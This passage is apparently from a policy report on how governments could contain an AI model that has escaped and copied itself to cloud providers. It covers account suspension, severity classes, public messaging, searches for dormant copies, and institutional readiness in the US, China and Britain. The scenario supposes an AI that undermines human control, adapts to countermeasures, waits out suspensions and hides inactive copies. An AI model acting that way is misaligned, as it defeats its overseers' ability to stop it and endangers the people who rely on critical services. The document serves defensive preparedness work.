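The American cloud company can probably suspend the account under its own terms of service, so CISA may not need a court order. It does need to be able to phone someone at the company who has the authority to cut off a paying customer at night. CISA should ask the company to preserve the files and logs before deleting anything, because they may show whether there are other copies. If the company refuses to suspend the account, CISA will need a legal power to order the suspension.

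The European copy is harder to stop because an American agency may have no legal power over the company running it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a government can more easily cut off computing on its own territory. CISA needs a counterpart in the country where the copy is running, who can contact the company and, if necessary, use local law. It is already Saturday morning there, so the counterpart must be reachable on weekends.

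The two companies should try to suspend the accounts at the same time, in case one copy reacts to the loss of the other. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from "adversarial" incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control and may adapt to the response. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people can quickly reset, like a halt in stock trading. For adversarial incidents, he recommends deliberate measures that become stronger if necessary and stay in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

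The cloud case may call for both. A cloud company could automatically suspend any account running files that the developer had reported as stolen or escaped. But automatically lifting the suspension an hour later would be a mistake if the model could wait for it to end.

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes of severity:

| Class | Measures against an adversarial AI system | When it might apply to the copied model |
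|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Two known copies, both at companies willing to help |
| 1 | Shutting down parts of networks, denying access to computing, and coordinating with other countries | Copies keep appearing at new companies |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects | Copies control essential systems and threaten human survival |

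The case begins in class 0 and will probably stay there if people act quickly. Gruetzemacher's framework is conceptual and leaves out detection and verification, so it doesn't show how officials would know the case had reached class 1. They would need to agree on signs beforehand, such as finding a copy at a third company.

The American players doubted that their government could carry out even a targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial controls. They wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems and turning them off, and thought the government had not made one. Manufacturers, including foreign ones, would have to help because the United States imports many of these systems.

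### What to tell the public and other governments

By Saturday afternoon, journalists may have heard about the suspended accounts. The European officials thought specific, practical information for the people most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence. Other cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure should therefore be the first to hear what to look for and whom to call. Officials can then explain in a public statement what they know, what they don't know and when they will give an update.

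The statement should also tell people what they don't need to do. In two of the American sessions, players worried about panic or about how people might try to protect themselves. If there is no sign of danger to home computers, officials should say so before people disconnect medical devices or security systems.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation must come early enough for other countries to help contain the incident. CISA should therefore contact its European counterpart as soon as it learns of the European copy, even if nobody yet knows who is responsible.

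Deciding what to tell rivals is harder. The European officials considered whether to share intelligence only with small groups of trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. CISA could send technical warning signs to every country with large data centers and share evidence about the culprit only with allies. China could then search its own data centers before the US government had decided whether to blame it. The technical message shouldn't reveal where any copy is, since another government might want to steal it.

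Chatham House also recommends channels that connect technical experts with policymakers. A minister who receives a list of file names and network addresses may not know how serious the danger is, so someone has to explain it in ordinary language. That person should know the minister's office before the emergency.

### When it is over

By Sunday evening, both accounts are offline and nobody has found another copy. The hospitals and other customers want normal service back. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting restrictions too early, because a contained system could have left inactive copies elsewhere. If officials restore full service before removing the threat, they may have to contain it again.

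An institution can't prove that no copies of an AI system remain, but it can estimate how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden copy, and that each search would find it half the time. After one search that finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11 percent. After five, it falls below 1 percent. This assumes that the searches are independent. If all five use a method that misses inactive copies, the last four add almost nothing, so some searches should use different methods and people.

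The institution could settle its conditions for ending the emergency beforehand:

- Analysts have accounted for every copy they found.
- The developer has fixed the weakness that let the model out, and an outside expert has checked the repair.
- Cloud companies have completed the agreed searches without finding another copy.
- The lead agency, rather than the developer, declares the emergency over and names who will keep watching.

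Recovery is easier if essential services can operate for a while without the affected computers. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know its side effects are manageable. In the cloud case, CISA has more freedom to isolate the data center if a hospital can run for two days on a backup system. Paying for that backup system is therefore part of preparing for an AI emergency.

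### How much a missing capability matters

Governments usually prepare by ranking threats by likelihood and impact, which can leave them ready for a different form of disaster than the one that occurs. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

Their alternative, capability-based planning, is to identify which abilities would help across many possible emergencies. They define a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off access to a model that customers are using. They varied three features within each class of threat to get a wide range of scenarios. For loss of control, one was whether the AI had improved itself.

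Raters considered whether each capability would be relevant in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and what damage it might do.

The pilot found that coordination was widely useful but containment was more often decisive. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, none of which had a realistic substitute. The team thought that governments would usually have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control, compared with 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could handle more of the response.

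The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers describe their evidence as limited and underpowered. The result of 12 out of 13 therefore justifies a larger study, but it is not reliable enough for a government to use in setting its budget.

The cloud case shows why a response might need many capabilities at once. CISA needs a contact to reach the cloud company and an analyst to tell the company which account to suspend. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is about 28 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, it rises to about 89 percent. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which real failures are not, but several small weaknesses can still make a response much less likely to work.

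Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government with only some of these capabilities may effectively have none, which is probably too pessimistic. In the cloud case, a good list of phone numbers could be enough to get the American account suspended, even if the European copy kept running. A government that can't afford every capability should still start with the cheapest ones.

### An enlarged CAISI

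The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding America's CAISI into "CAISI+", which could do much of this work. It would have separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. Its director could issue warnings through the channels the government uses for terrorism. The director would also advise the president on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior National Security Council officials, which would help the duty officer get a decision at 3 a.m.

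CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up. Running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's present budget. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year, which is within the range for running costs.

The proposal also includes a secure facility where staff could study a model's weights. The proposal cites research suggesting that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough, compared with the 16,000 used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Securing the facility would be harder, because it would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Work on it would have to start long before an emergency.

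CAISI+ would be strongest at confirming what had happened and getting the president's attention, but it might not have the power to make a cloud company act. Under the proposal, the White House would study whether existing laws are sufficient and report any gaps to Congress. That is a reasonable way to avoid creating unnecessary powers, but the study would have to finish before an emergency. Developers might also be more willing to share bad news with a mainly advisory CAISI+ than with an agency that could shut them down.

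### China and Britain

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The wider system assigns responsibilities and lets the government mobilize resources quickly. It works in four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

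In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and safety frameworks like those of American developers.

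China would therefore probably find it easier to choose a leader for the cloud case than to detect it. Its registration rules cover services offered to the public, so officials might not know that an unreleased model existed. Monitoring the official service would also miss a copy running elsewhere.

Britain has strong technical expertise but is less clear about who is responsible. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a review of all 23 national response capabilities, and for the first time a team challenged the results. Mengesha and colleagues consider this review the only current route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. No official body is responsible for working out what departments would need for an AI crisis.

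The Government Office for Science has also published five scenarios for the future of AI (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). They describe possible worlds and are less useful for deciding who would call a cloud company. Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their own crisis scenarios could happen in at least two of the five, so officials could use both sets together. In December 2026, the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) considered how Andy Burnham's government could navigate the risks of AI.

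Britain could fix its main weakness fairly easily by naming one department to lead. The AI Security Institute could supply the analysts, but it would still lack the legal power to demand access if a developer refused to cooperate.

### How prepared 24 countries are

Other governments have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rated 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. It found stable incident reporting in only about a quarter of them. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40 percent had them for emergency response, recovery and review, and fewer than 30 percent had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

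Many countries could therefore detect a danger without being ready to respond to it or warn their neighbors. But the researchers, most of them at Chinese institutions, used only public information available by August 31, 2026, so their scores could be too low for a country with a good secret plan or too high for one with an impressive plan that nobody had practiced.

### A checklist for judging an institution

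Exercises are a good way to find out whether an emergency plan works. The RAND sessions took two hours and required no preparation from players, so almost any government could repeat them. A better test would also include developers and cloud companies, using their real emergency contacts. The World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise of this broader kind in April 2026 to test how countries would share information and mobilize staff during a disease outbreak.

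An institution also needs money it can spend immediately. If it has to hire specialists or rent computers within hours, it can't wait for legislators to approve a budget. A legislature could create a reserve in advance, limit what officials may spend it on, and require them to account for their spending afterward.

A review should follow every serious emergency and every exercise. Someone outside the agency that managed the response should lead it, because that agency may have made some of the mistakes. Companies may agree to take part, but the reviewer will need legal power to obtain records from any that refuse.

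The table gives a test for each requirement. "Agreement" includes executive orders and arrangements between agencies, as well as contracts with companies.

| Requirement | How to test it | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock contact | Call at 3 a.m. on a holiday. Someone answers and can wake the person who decides. | Agreement |
| Technical staff who can read the evidence | Give them real logs. They can explain what happened without relying on the developer. | Agreement for borrowed experts; usually a statute for special pay and hiring rules |
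| Standing access | Ask for a developer's logs or a cloud company's records. They arrive within hours. | Agreement if the company is willing; statute if it refuses |
| A clear lead | Ask officials in three agencies who is in charge. They give the same answer. | Agreement |
| Legal authority | Ask which official can order a shutdown and under which law. The institution can name both. | Statute |
| Money that does not wait for a vote | Ask how it would pay for specialists and computers tonight. The money is already available. | Statute |
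| Regular exercises with developers | Look at the last exercise. It included developers and cloud companies, and someone fixed the problems it revealed. | Agreement |
| Review afterward | Find the last review. An outsider led it, and the institution acted on the findings. | Agreement for a voluntary review; statute to compel evidence |
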